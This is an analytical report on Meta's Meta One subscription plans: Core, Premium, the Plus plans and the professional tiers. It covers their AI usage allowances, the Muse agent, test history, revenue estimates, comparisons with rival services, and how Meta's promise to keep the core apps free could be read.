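One Core subscription covers the accounts a person has linked in Accounts Center. This is more generous than the British ad-free subscription, which costs extra for each additional account. But Meta tells Premium subscribers to put all their profiles in the same Accounts Center if they want the benefits everywhere. Someone who has deliberately kept Facebook and Instagram separate would have to link them or lose some of the benefits they paid for.

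The last condition is that Meta must offer the plan in the subscriber's country, and this is hard to check. In September, Meta told the press that the plans were available globally, though it was introducing them gradually. On 25 November, its overview of the plans still opened with a notice that Meta One was "in limited testing" and not available everywhere, but further down the page Meta wrote that the service was becoming available globally. The notice was still on the Core page on 4 December, eleven weeks after the launch.

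Meta may simply have forgotten to remove the notice, since its help pages are inconsistent in other ways too. In July, Meta said people could subscribe only through its phone apps. By late November, it described Premium as available on the web too, while the overview still said web sign-up would come later. But the notice may also be partly accurate, because a gradual launch leaves some people waiting. Meta tells anyone who can't find a plan that it may not be available to them yet, but doesn't say how long they might have to wait.

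### Which privacy policy covers a WhatsApp subscriber

Two privacy policies apply to people who pay for WhatsApp Plus or get it through Core. Meta's Privacy Policy covers information about the subscription, such as the renewal date and payment information. WhatsApp's own policy covers how the subscriber uses the app, including the paid features. Meta says this is because it offers the subscription, as WhatsApp's parent company, while WhatsApp provides the service.

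When a subscriber renews on the 15th of the month, for example, Meta's policy governs the record of that payment. WhatsApp's policy governs how the company may use the information that the same person pinned 20 chats and picked a pink theme. Apple or Google handles the payment, so Meta may never receive the full card number.

The split makes little difference to someone who already uses Facebook or Instagram, because Meta's policy covers them anyway. It matters more to people who use WhatsApp but avoid Meta's other apps. When they subscribe, Meta gets a record of them as paying customers under the policy it uses for Facebook and Instagram. Meta doesn't say on the Core page whether it uses such records to choose ads. The subscription doesn't give Meta access to the content of their personal messages, which remain end-to-end encrypted.

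## How the Plus plans connect to Meta's paid AI

Meta sells Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus separately, each with extras for one app but no additional use of Meta's AI. It reserves the additional AI for its bundles, Reuters reported at the September launch. The two bundles for individuals, Core at $7.99 a month and Premium at $19.99, both include all three Plus plans. Four professional plans for creators and businesses also combine the Plus features with more AI.

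### Why Meta limits AI use

Unlike a theme or a ringtone, an AI image has to be made when someone asks for it. A model generates it on expensive chips in a data centre, which leaves less capacity for other people's requests.

Some requests take much more computing than others. Five seconds of video contain more than a hundred frames that have to fit together, so a video generally takes far more computing than a single picture. Text usually takes less, but long reasoning can make it take a lot too. A language model runs a new calculation for each small piece of text it writes. When it reasons, it writes intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps can be many times longer than the answer.

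Unlimited use at a fixed price would therefore be risky for Meta. If a short video cost Meta 10 cents to make (an illustrative figure), a subscriber who made two a day would cost it about $6 a month. That is more than the $5.59 Meta keeps from a Core subscription if Apple takes 30%. People who want to make that many videos are also among the most likely to subscribe.

TechRepublic's *Meta Adds Paid Subscription Tiers Across Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp* compared this kind of AI to cloud capacity, with basic use free and heavier use metered. Companies that rent computing power often pay for whatever they use, but Meta charges subscribers a fixed price and caps their use. Subscribers therefore won't get an unexpected bill, but they can reach their limit.

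### How the AI usage allowance works

The AI usage allowance caps how much costly AI work a user can request in a period. Meta set out the rules on a help page that, in August, still described its test plans.

Everyone gets a free allowance that refreshes daily, and people who use it up can wait or subscribe. The paid allowance covers generating and editing images and videos with Meta's advanced models. During the tests it also covered Thinking mode, a setting for complex questions that worked only in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website. Meta has promised to keep basic AI use free, but the help page doesn't define basic use.

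All the profiles a subscriber has linked in Accounts Center share one allowance, so someone who makes twenty images on Instagram has less left to use on Facebook. Linking another profile doesn't increase the allowance. Subscribers can't sell their unused allowance or give it to a friend.

The paid allowance renews at the start of each billing cycle, and any unused part expires. A person who subscribed on the 12th gets a new allowance on the 12th of the next month. A monthly allowance suits people who use AI in bursts, such as to make thirty pictures for a wedding in one evening. It also benefits Meta, because light users pay for capacity they never use.

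If the same person uses up the allowance by the 15th, they have to wait almost four weeks for more, while a free user who runs out waits only for the daily limit to refresh. Meta doesn't say whether paying subscribers can fall back on the free limit in the meantime. It would be odd if they couldn't, since they would then be worse off than free users. Larger plans have larger allowances, so upgrading may help, but the page lists no way to buy a little extra for one month.

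Meta gives no exact limits for images and videos, but it does for Conversation Focus, a feature of its AI glasses that amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to. Owners get three free hours a month, and Premium subscribers get 15, according to Thurrott's *Meta Introduces Monthly Usage Limit for an Accessibility Feature*. That is about six minutes a day for free or half an hour with Premium. Unused hours don't carry over either.

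Meta published the limit on 30 June. Engadget's *Meta puts rate limits on its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature* said Meta made the change quietly, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features*, saw it as part of an effort to offset Meta's huge spending on AI. Computing costs may not explain this limit, though. If the glasses process the sound themselves, another hour of use costs Meta almost nothing, and the limit mainly gives owners a reason to buy Premium.

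### The Muse models and the Muse agent

Meta introduced Muse, its newer family of AI models, after running into problems with its earlier Llama models, according to The Decoder's *Meta One*. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that one of these models, Muse Spark 1.1, can split a large task into parts and hand them to several subagents that work at the same time. It can also operate a computer, either by writing a script or by clicking and typing as a person would. Such tasks can take many more steps than answering a single question.

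Meta's descriptions of Core and Premium mention only "advanced image and video models", so subscribers can't tell which Muse model makes their pictures. They also may not get a better model by paying. Meta offered "more access" during the tests, which suggests that free users could use the same models, but less often.

Muse is also the name of a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September, a week before the wider launch of Meta One. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, and uses a built-in browser to carry out tasks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists two paid plans for the agent, at $20 and $100 a month. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* gives the plans' names as Power and Maximum.

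Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the paid plans help cover computing costs. The agent shows no ads, though Meta is looking at ways to earn money from commerce.

Meta's list of Meta One plans doesn't include the agent. An American who wants both Premium and the cheaper paid version of Muse would apparently have to pay $39.99 a month for two separate subscriptions.

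### The tests from May to August

In May, Meta announced tests of two AI plans, Meta One Plus at $7.99 a month and Meta One Premium at $19.99. The Decoder reported that the tests would begin in June in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. According to BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money*, Gleit pitched the plans as a way to use Meta's AI more and ask it harder questions, on phones, computers or glasses.

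The two plans had the same features but different limits. Premium gave subscribers more use of Thinking mode and let them make more images and videos, as MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business* also reported.

Press accounts disagree about whether Meta's AI subscriptions included the extras from the social Plus plans. Siegler, a technology writer at Spyglass, thought Meta One Plus had nothing to do with the social plans and found the shared name confusing. But Fox 10 Phoenix reported that the AI subscriptions would bundle premium features across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

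Siegler's reading better fits Meta's rules for the test plans, which describe only AI benefits. Some of those features worked inside Facebook and Instagram, which may explain the other account. Meta may also have changed the plans during the tests. In late June, a Meta employee described Meta One as a way to unlock both premium features in the three apps and more AI.

Meta planned separate tests for creators and businesses in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh. The two plans at that stage were Essential at $14.99 and Advanced at $49.99. According to TechRepublic's May report, Essential included a verified badge, protection from impersonation and an expanded page of links. Advanced added tools for visibility, analytics and scheduling.

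By late August, the plans for individuals had changed. *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (Hutchinson, 2026) described images posted by the app researcher Radu Oncescu that showed a new package called Core alongside Premium. Both included the three Plus plans and more image and video generation. Hutchinson called the Plus plans "profile verification packages" with better account support, apparently confusing them with Meta Verified.

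EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* listed Core at $7.99 and Premium at $19.99, both with limited availability. So some users could buy a bundle of social extras and AI before the September launch.

### Whether Core replaced Meta One Plus

Core replaced Meta One Plus as the cheaper of the two AI subscriptions for individuals. It has the same $7.99 price, and Meta's November list of plans doesn't include Meta One Plus. The help page on AI usage still mentioned Meta One Plus in August, but that page was already several weeks old.

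The biggest change is that the $7.99 Core plan now clearly includes Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus. If Siegler was right about the original plan, an American who wanted the AI and all three Plus plans in May needed four subscriptions, totaling $18.96 a month. Core costs less than half that for the same features, provided that its AI allowance is as large as the old plan's.

Outsiders cannot check that, because Meta published no figure for either plan. Meta could have reduced the allowance to offset the cost of the Plus features, but it had little need to, because they cost almost nothing to supply.

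Meta also no longer lists thinking mode among the benefits. It says Core's allowance covers features "such as" image and video generation, and it describes Premium's in much the same words. That wording doesn't rule out extra reasoning, so subscribers may still get it. But Meta now presents both plans mainly as a way to make more pictures and videos, whereas in May it also promoted Premium for hard questions.

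The change also makes the names a little less confusing. Meta One Plus sounded like a bundle of the Plus plans but was apparently an AI subscription. Core does bundle those plans, though that isn't clear from its name.

### What each plan contains

On 15 September Meta launched Core and Premium more widely, together with four professional plans. Two of these, Expert and Max, were new tiers above the two it had announced for testing in May. The table gives US monthly prices and Meta's own wording for the size of each AI allowance.

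| Plan | Price | Includes | AI usage allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus, WhatsApp Plus | $3.99, $3.99 and $2.99 | Extras for one app each | No increase listed |
| Core | $7.99 | All three Plus plans | "More" |
| Premium | $19.99 | Everything in Core | "Expanded" |
| Essential | $14.99 | Benefits of all three Plus plans, plus professional tools | "More" |
| Advanced | $49.99 | Everything in Essential | "Even more" |
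| Expert | Between Advanced and Max | Everything in Advanced | "Expanded" |
| Max | $499 | Everything in Expert | "Maximum" |

The plans form two separate series that both start from the Plus features. Premium builds on Core, while Advanced, Expert and Max build on Essential. None of the professional plans includes Premium by name.

Meta's labels for the AI allowances, "more" and "expanded", are vague. If they mean the same in both series, Essential has the same allowance as Core, and a creator has to buy Expert to get as much as a Premium subscriber, but Meta doesn't confirm this. A creator who mainly wants to make AI videos may want to compare any limits Meta shows at sign-up before paying for a professional plan.

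In the professional plans, creators can use the allowance for images and videos, as individuals do. Businesses get more replies from Meta Business Agent, an AI system that answers customers' messages at any hour, mostly on WhatsApp Business. A shop could therefore use up its allowance answering customers' questions, even if its staff never use the AI themselves.

Essential subscribers can also use Facebook's creator assistant more. It comments on how their posts perform, who sees them and how they earn money. Eligible creators can start using it for free.

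### The professional plans

Essential includes what Meta Verified's Standard plan offered at the same price, and adds the Plus features, more AI and a page of up to 20 links for the subscriber's Instagram bio. It also includes three terabytes of online storage for projects made in Edits, Meta's video editing app.

Existing Meta Verified customers may lose some access to support by switching to Meta One, however. The Standard plan let them write to a support agent at any hour. In Meta One, Advanced is the lowest plan for which Meta lists chats with a human agent, and it limits subscribers to one a month. Essential subscribers may still get some help, since Meta calls the benefit in Advanced "additional" support.

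The more expensive plans mostly raise the limits on the same tools.

| | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people who can use the Instagram account | None listed | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Instagram posts with clickable links, per month | None listed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Facebook reels with clickable links, per month | None listed | 8 | 20 | Unlimited |
| Credits for WhatsApp broadcasts to customers | None listed | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
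| Chats with a human agent, per month | None listed | 1 | 5 | As many as needed |
| Storage for Edits projects | 3 TB | 6 TB | 15 TB | 30 TB |

Advanced adds the most to what a subscriber can do, because most of the tools in the table start at that tier. Subscribers can let colleagues post to an Instagram account without sharing the password. They can schedule Instagram posts up to a year ahead and Stories up to 30 days ahead, and download their statistics as a spreadsheet. Facebook can also automatically send follow invitations to people who react to a subscriber's content.

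Some of the tools protect a creator's work. Advanced subscribers get a notification when someone else uses their Facebook content, and can act on two such cases a month. They can also ask Instagram twice a month to credit them on copies of their reels. Expert raises both limits to four, and Max to six. Even on Max, a creator whose videos get copied every day would have to choose which cases to pursue.

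Max costs about ten times as much as Advanced, but few of its limits are ten times as high. It includes ten times as many broadcast credits, five times as much storage and only three times as many Instagram posts with links. Subscribers also get a call with an adviser every six months to review their content strategy, and can protect up to 50 business accounts. At almost $6,000 a year, Max makes most sense for a company with a large social media team and many customers to message. Meta had already charged a similar price, $499.99 a month, for its top Meta Verified plan.

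Several benefits, such as better placement in search and a chance to be featured in the Facebook Feed, affect how many people see a subscriber's posts. Meta gives no figures for how much they help.

Meta also said at the launch that Meta One would soon expand to Edits and its AI glasses. By November, the list of plans included storage for Edits. The promise about glasses is harder to interpret because Premium had already offered more Conversation Focus on the glasses since the summer. Meta presumably had further features or other plans in mind.

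### Why people buy the bundles

Meta said that in early testing, more than half of bundle subscribers used both the AI features and what it calls expression features, such as custom icons and animated reactions. It also said that AI tools were among the top reasons people subscribed, citing Restyle, which changes the look of a photo or video as the user instructs, such as by turning a street scene into a watercolour.

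If the figures are representative, they support Meta's decision to sell the two together, since a bundle works best when buyers want more than one part of it. Someone can use the two together by altering a photo with Restyle's AI, posting it as a Story and keeping it up for 48 hours with Instagram Plus. Like the fonts and stickers, the AI changes how a post looks.

But "more than half" could mean 51% or 90%. At 51%, almost half of subscribers left at least one part of the plan unused. The figure also doesn't show how often people used each part. A subscriber who tried Restyle once and changed an app icon once might count as having used both.

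It also doesn't show whether people would have paid for the AI alone. Someone who buys Core for Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus gets the larger AI allowance anyway and may well try it, so later use is weak evidence of why they subscribed. The finding on why people subscribed is more relevant, but "among the top reasons" could mean first or fifth, and Meta gave no ranking or percentages.

It is also unclear how many of these people kept paying. AI image tools are fun to try, but a person can restyle some photos in the first week and then lose interest. Meta could show that the bundle has lasting appeal by publishing the share of subscribers who renew after three or six months. It could also compare renewal rates between subscribers who use the AI and those who use only the other features.

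People who choose a bundle in an early test are also likely to be keener on AI than other users, so the test results may not apply as well to everyone else. EMARKETER found that nine in ten US internet users had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3% had tried it, even though Meta has built it into its apps. This low use may be why Meta included the Plus plans in its AI subscriptions, since they give people who have never used Meta AI another reason to subscribe.

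### Premium compared with ChatGPT and Google's plans

In May, The Decoder described Meta's AI pricing as the same model OpenAI and Google use, with people paying for more computing, longer reasoning and more images and video. Premium's price is also similar to theirs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in 2023, and Google introduced its AI Pro plan at $19.99 in 2025. Both companies also sell plans at other prices.

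The plans differ more in what comes with the AI. Google's AI Pro launched with two terabytes of storage for files, photos and email, which is useful to people who already keep their documents with Google. Meta adds extras for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, such as the Super Hearts in Premium. These extras are of little use to people who don't use those apps much, and they give someone who wants help with a report or a spreadsheet little reason to choose Premium.

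Meta also divides its AI between plans differently from OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI gave subscribers to its existing $20 ChatGPT Plus plan an agent that could browse websites and carry out tasks. Meta sells more use of its own agent through the separate Muse plans, which also start at $20. For errands and longer tasks, the $20 Muse plan is therefore a closer rival to ChatGPT Plus than Premium is. Premium better suits people who want to make many images and videos and post them on Meta's apps.

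## How much money the subscriptions bring in

Meta does not publish what it earns from Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, or from all its subscriptions together. It counts that money in "other revenue", the line in its accounts for what its apps earn outside advertising. Other revenue was about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $63.06 billion from advertising. The evidence suggests that only a small part of the $1.1 billion came from subscribers.

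### What other revenue includes

Most of Meta's other revenue probably comes from businesses that pay to message their customers on WhatsApp, such as banks sending login codes, airlines sending boarding passes and shops sending discount offers. Meta combines this income with subscription income, so other revenue can rise when businesses send more messages, even if subscription income doesn't grow.

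Other revenue was growing fast before the Plus plans existed. It reached $690 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 59% in a year, mostly from WhatsApp messaging and Meta Verified, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). It rose to $801 million in the fourth quarter. Meta earned $1.29 billion outside advertising in the first quarter of 2026, but that includes Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and glasses. If Reality Labs earned about as much as it did in the next two quarters, other revenue was roughly $850 million.

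The line reached $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the next call, gives $1.1 billion for the third quarter and growth of 59%. Meta (2026) reported total revenue of $64.601 billion. Subtracting advertising revenue and the $443 million from Reality Labs leaves $1.098 billion, which confirms the $1.1 billion figure.

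Growth in other revenue slowed in the first full quarter after the Plus plans went on sale. Other revenue rose by roughly $100 million between the second and third quarters, so even if messaging didn't grow at all, new subscription income was running at no more than about $400 million a year. The slowdown doesn't prove that the plans sold badly, because changes in messaging revenue could easily hide subscription income, and the wider launch of Meta One came only two weeks before the quarter ended.

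In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) in July, Evercore analyst Mark Mahaney asked Li what the main cause of the 73% growth was and how sustainable it was. Li named both messaging and subscriptions but elaborated only on messaging. She said more businesses were paying for it and they were sending more messages, with marketing messages adding the most. She didn't say how much of the growth came from each source or give a forecast.

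### What Meta's executives have said about subscriptions

Subscriptions got only a few sentences on the main July call. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta had just launched Meta One and would offer more tiers and prices as demand grew. Li presented subscriptions as one of two additional ways to make money, along with charging developers to use Meta's AI models. Neither gave a revenue target or subscriber count.

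By the October call, most of what Zuckerberg said about subscriptions concerned Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. He said Meta would charge people for more use or more advanced models, and would take a fee from businesses when the agent helped them make a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reported these plans.

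Zuckerberg usually prefers to build a huge audience before looking for income. With Muse, according to *Meta's Muse AI* by Sunny K S, he said Meta would work on making money "somewhat sooner" than usual because the computing costs so much and people were already shopping through the agent. He also expected Muse to increase paid subscriptions among owners of Meta's glasses, which the company does not price for large hardware profits.

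The Plus plans are a minor part of this strategy. If Muse becomes a large business, other revenue might rise steeply without any increase in demand for Instagram Plus.

### The 15 million subscriptions and trials

Meta has given only one count, of 15 million "subscriptions and trials" for Meta One by 15 September. That counts sign-ups, including trials, so the number of people paying was certainly lower.

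Apart from the free trials, the 15 million figure may count some people more than once. Someone who buys Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus separately presumably counts twice, and Meta hasn't explained whether a Core subscriber counts once or once for each plan in the bundle. *Meta's subscription push lifts Instagram in-app purchase revenue 475 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes the 15 million as the total "to date", which may include people who had already left if Meta counted that way. Meta also hasn't given a number for each plan, so the 15 million could include many creators on expensive plans or hardly any.

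Even if the 15 million were all different people, they would be only about 0.4% of Meta's daily users. An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in the third quarter, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The share was bound to be low at first, because Meta reached 15 million during a phased rollout, when many users could not yet buy a plan, according to Reuters.

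### What 15 million payments would be worth

If all 15 million were paying the US price of Instagram Plus, $3.99 a month, the total would be about $718 million a year. After app store commissions, Meta would keep about $503 million at a 30% rate or $610 million at 15%.

Meta plans capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and computing equipment (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The $718 million would be about 0.5% of that, and would cover less than two days of spending at Meta's third-quarter rate.

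The next table uses different assumptions. The plan mixes and the average price of $2.50 are invented for illustration. The last column uses $140 billion, the middle of Meta's range.

| Assumption | Payments per year, before commissions | Share of 2026 capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million people pay $3.99 a month | $718 million | 0.5% |
| A third were trials that lapsed, so 10 million pay $3.99 | $479 million | 0.3% |
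| 15 million pay an average of $2.50, because many live in cheaper countries | $450 million | 0.3% |
| 10 million pay an average of $2.50 | $300 million | 0.2% |
| 60% pay $3.99, 30% buy Core at $7.99 and 10% buy Premium at $19.99 | $1.2 billion | 0.9% |
| All 15 million buy Core at $7.99 | $1.4 billion | 1.0% |
| All 15 million buy Premium at $19.99 | $3.6 billion | 2.6% |

Lower prices abroad could greatly reduce the total. Four Indian subscribers to Instagram Plus bring in roughly as much as one American. Bundles raise the total. In the row with three kinds of plan, the 10% of subscribers who buy Premium together pay almost as much as the 60% who buy a single plan.

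The more expensive rows also overstate Meta's gain, because part of every Core or Premium payment covers the cost of the AI. Meta would therefore keep less of Core's extra $4 than of the first $3.99.

Cancellations would lower all the totals, since every row is calculated with 12 payments per subscriber a year. If 5% of subscribers left each month and nobody replaced them, 15 million people paying $3.99 would bring in about $550 million over the year instead of $718 million. At 10% a month, the total would be about $430 million, and fewer than three in ten would still be subscribed after a year. Meta has not published its cancellation rate. It will also gain new subscribers, but at a 10% cancellation rate it would need 1.5 million in the first month to replace those who left.

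### What app store estimates suggest

Market research firms' estimates of spending inside phone apps provide a rough check on these sums. Rojas reports that average daily spending in Instagram rose 475%, from $209,000 to $1.2 million in September. In Facebook, it rose 143% to $528,000. The combined increase was about $1.3 million a day, which would come to $475 million over a year.

That estimate is in the same range as the more cautious rows of the table. It leaves out WhatsApp and anything people paid on the web, so the full increase may be larger. But the estimate is less reliable than it looks. Rojas credits identical figures to two firms, Appfigures and Apptopia, though one compares September to the previous week and the other to the previous eight weeks. Both are unlikely to be right. The rise also began in the week of 9 September, several days before Meta announced the wider launch,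 though the phased rollout could explain that.

Multiplying a launch week's revenue by 52 is a risky way to estimate annual revenue. If 300,000 people took out monthly subscriptions that week and nobody joined afterwards, each person would pay 12 times in a year, but the forecast would count 52 payments. Free trials cause the opposite error, because people who start one in the launch week don't pay until later. New sign-ups after September would also raise the total.

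Before September, Instagram and Facebook together took in about $426,000 a day, or some $39 million a quarter, and the Plus plans had been on sale since late May. That is less than 4% of Meta's other revenue of $1.1 billion. Even if WhatsApp and the web had brought in twice as much again, messaging would still have accounted for most of other revenue. At the September rate, the two apps would take in about $159 million a quarter, which would make subscribers a noticeable part of other revenue for the first time. The accounts for October to December will be the first to cover a whole quarter of Meta One.

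Rojas also notes that Americans accounted for 32% of spending in Instagram and 39% in Facebook, higher shares than usual, and concludes that they are subscribing at a higher rate than people elsewhere. The difference in prices may explain some of their high share. If Americans pay twice as much as the average subscriber abroad, they can bring in 32% of the money while making up only 19% of subscribers.

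### How far the income could grow

Other figures are much larger. In one published scenario, 175 million people pay Meta a total of $8.4 billion a year. That total assumes each of them pays $4 a month for all 12 months, with no free trials, cancellations or lower prices in some countries, and it includes the app stores' commission. The scenario also assumes that almost 5% of Meta's daily users will pay, about 12 times the share that 15 million represents.

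According to Rojas, two banks, BNP Paribas and Truist, expect the subscriptions to add $13.5 billion in revenue by 2028 and $20 billion by 2030, respectively. If these are yearly sums, Meta would need about 280 million people paying $4 a month, or about 140 million paying $8, to reach BNP Paribas's figure. It would need more than 400 million paying $4 to reach Truist's. The forecasts make more sense if the banks expect many people to buy AI plans or businesses to buy the professional ones, since 10 million businesses paying $49.99 a month would bring in $6 billion a year.

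Snapchat is the most useful comparison, because Snapchat+ also started at $3.99 a month and sells similar extras to people who already use the app for free. In February 2026, Snapchat's owner, Snap, announced that its paid plans had passed 25 million subscribers and were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Snapchat had about 474 million daily users at the time, so a little over 5% were paying, and each subscriber brought in about $40 a year.

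The scenario of 175 million payers therefore assumes that Meta can persuade nearly as large a share of its users to pay as Snapchat has. This is possible, but Snapchat took more than three years to reach that share. Its users are also mostly young people who share pictures with close friends, and Story extras and chat themes depend on that habit. Meta's 3.64 billion users include many who use only WhatsApp and many in countries where Meta charges much less. Meta collected 15 million sign-ups within four months of the May launch, which is fast in absolute numbers but mostly reflects the size of its audience.

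Telegram, a messaging app, has persuaded a smaller share of its users to subscribe. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said at the end of 2024 that Telegram Premium had more than 12 million subscribers. Telegram had reported 950 million monthly users that summer, so about 1.3% paid. The same share of Meta's daily users would be 46 million people, who would pay $2.2 billion a year at $4 a month. The comparison is rough because Telegram's count is monthly, so it includes people who rarely open the app and are unlikely to pay for it. Telegram Premium also offers practical benefits such as larger file uploads and faster downloads, which may make it a better deal than WhatsApp Plus.

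X Premium is harder to compare with the Plus plans. It offers a blue tick, more prominent replies and more use of Grok, X's AI chatbot, so it resembles Meta's professional plans more than Instagram Plus. Even a precise count of X Premium subscribers would therefore be weak evidence of demand for Instagram Plus features such as fonts and 48-hour Stories.

### Whether subscriptions can pay for Meta's AI

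When Meta launched the plans in May, press coverage linked them to investors' worries about its spending on AI. Those worries have grown since. Capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow, the money left from running the business after that spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion, Gerut reported.

Subscriptions give Meta a steady monthly income, while advertisers can cut their budgets quickly in a recession. Most of what Meta receives for the decorative features after app store commissions is profit. Someone who pays $3.99 a month adds $34 to $41 a year after commissions, compared with the about $70 a year that Meta's apps already bring in per daily user worldwide, at the third quarter's rate.

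The Plus plans also get people used to paying Meta. A person who already has a subscription can move to a more expensive one in a few taps. If a tenth of the 15 million moved from a $3.99 plan to Premium, Meta would take in an extra $288 million a year, a 40% increase. Such upgrades may be worth more to Meta in the long run than the income from themes and icons. The extra income would help cover the cost of training AI models, which Zuckerberg described in October as a large fixed expense, provided subscribers' fees exceed the cost of the computing they use.

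That condition is harder to meet for AI than for ringtones. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse uses a lot of computing, but expected it to become at least ten times more efficient within a year. He said Muse could be highly profitable within several years if efficiency keeps improving quickly. Until then, Meta can avoid losing money on heavy users by limiting their use, but low limits would give people less reason to subscribe.

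Having too few payers is a bigger problem for Meta than the cost of serving them. If 5% of the first 10 million Muse users took the $20 plan, they would pay Meta $120 million a year, less than a thousandth of its planned capital expenditure. Revenue from the scenario of 175 million payers would cover only 6% of that expenditure.

Comparing a year of subscriptions with a year of capital expenditure makes the subscriptions look somewhat too small, because Meta will use the buildings and chips for years. If it spread $140 billion evenly over seven years, the cost would be $20 billion a year, and the $718 million from a year of subscriptions would cover 3.6% of that. But Meta also spent $72.2 billion in 2025 and expects to keep building, which adds to the yearly cost. It has to pay for electricity and staff as well.

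Subscribers also don't need to pay for all of this equipment, since much of it serves the advertising business. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and ads people see, and Zuckerberg credits it with much of the improvement in the ads. Advertising revenue in the third quarter was almost $13 billion higher than a year earlier. AI was responsible for only part of that increase, but a 1% increase in one quarter's advertising revenue is about $630 million, nearly as much as 15 million people would pay for Instagram Plus in a year.

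Subscriptions may therefore cover the cost of the AI that subscribers themselves use, and perhaps leave a profit. They are currently far too small to fund Meta's whole AI programme, and Meta's executives don't claim that they can. Li told analysts in July that cash from operations was the "primary pillar" of Meta's financing, alongside borrowing and partnerships such as a joint data centre project with the investment firm BlackRock. Meta's operating cash comes almost entirely from advertising. In October, Zuckerberg said the strong cash flow from the core business would let Meta expand Muse before it makes a profit.

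## What it means that the core apps stay free

Meta said in January, May and September 2026 that people could keep using its apps without paying. Posting on Instagram, joining a Facebook group and calling a friend on WhatsApp are all still free. But Meta hasn't said which features count as core, and free use could get worse even if Meta never charges for any of these.

### What Meta promised

In January, Meta said the core apps would stay free for all users, according to Lacsina. In May, the Miami Herald (2026) wrote that the "core experiences" remained free and fully functional, and that Meta had carefully presented the plans as an addition, not a restriction. Meta also said its AI assistant would stay free but that heavy users would face caps, Tolomia reported. In September, the promise covered "core app functions" and "basic Meta AI usage", according to Reuters. BIZNEWS365's Japanese report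 *メタ、新サブスク「Meta One」開始 Instagram・WhatsApp横断でAI機能を拡張* (2026) also refers to the basic functions of each app and of Meta AI.

These are reporters' paraphrases, so the small differences between them may mean nothing. All of them leave room for at least three readings:

- Meta will never charge for anything that is free today. WhatsApp users who can pin three chats would always be able to pin three.
- Only the basic functions will stay free. Meta could start charging for Instagram's Close Friends list, for example, and say that it was never core.
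- Free users will not end up worse off. This would also rule out harm that involves no new charge, such as showing their posts to fewer people because others have paid.

In its reported statements, Meta promises only that basic functions will stay free. That is the easiest promise to keep, because Meta decides what is basic. The promise has no end date, but Meta could quietly drop it. For years Facebook's home page said the site was free "and always will be". Facebook removed the line in 2019, though it didn't start charging people to use the site.

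### How free use could get worse

Before Meta sold extra features, it usually made money from a popular new one by giving it to everyone, because people who spend longer in an app see more ads. Instagram made Close Friends free for everyone in 2018. Unlimited audience lists, the obvious next step, arrived in 2026 as a paid feature. A company that sells features has a reason to reserve some good new ones for subscribers, since few people will pay for a plan that lacks features they want.

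That alone doesn't make anyone worse off. Free users still have Close Friends, and they miss out only on an improvement that Meta might not have given them anyway.

The objection also assumes that some benefits are worth having only because other people lack them. A purple WhatsApp theme looks the same however many people have it, but only a few profiles can be at the top of a search. Suppose ten florists fit on the first screen of results, and three from further down pay to move up. Three who haven't paid drop off the screen. Meta has taken no feature away from them, but fewer customers will find them. If all 13 then buy the $49.99 Advanced plan, the results presumably return to their original order, and Meta collects about $650 a month.

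In May, BGR raised concerns that Meta might deliberately reduce the reach of businesses and creators who don't pay, and that the fees could put off people just starting out. BGR called this unclear and gave no evidence that Meta was doing it. The florists lose customers even if Meta doesn't intend to reduce their reach.

Nobody has to pay for a subscription, but a florist who turns down the plan still has to compete with florists who bought it. In May, TechRepublic described the plans as optional "for now" and quoted CNET's view that they mostly suit people such as influencers and businesses.

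A better reply is that most of the Plus features concern appearance. Nothing in WhatsApp Plus pushes anyone else down a list. Instagram Plus has exceptions, including Story Spotlight and the hidden Story preview, but having a Story appear slightly later in the line-up is a minor loss. The objection applies much more to the professional plans.

Meta also has a financial reason to avoid making the free apps worse. The average daily user brings in about twice as much as an Instagram Plus subscription adds, so Meta would need about two new subscribers to make up for each person who left.

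This protects free users only against changes that would make them leave. Hardly anyone will quit Instagram because an unfamiliar florist has dropped in the results. The florist can't easily leave either if its customers are there. And an Advanced subscriber pays $600 a year, more than eight average users bring in.

### Links, search, the feed and support

The table applies the two more demanding readings to benefits in the professional plans.

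| Benefit | What free users had before | Did Meta start charging for it? | Can it leave free users worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickable links in Instagram posts | Links in profiles and Stories | No | Slightly, if competitors' posts sell more |
| Better placement in search | Ordinary ranking | No | Yes |
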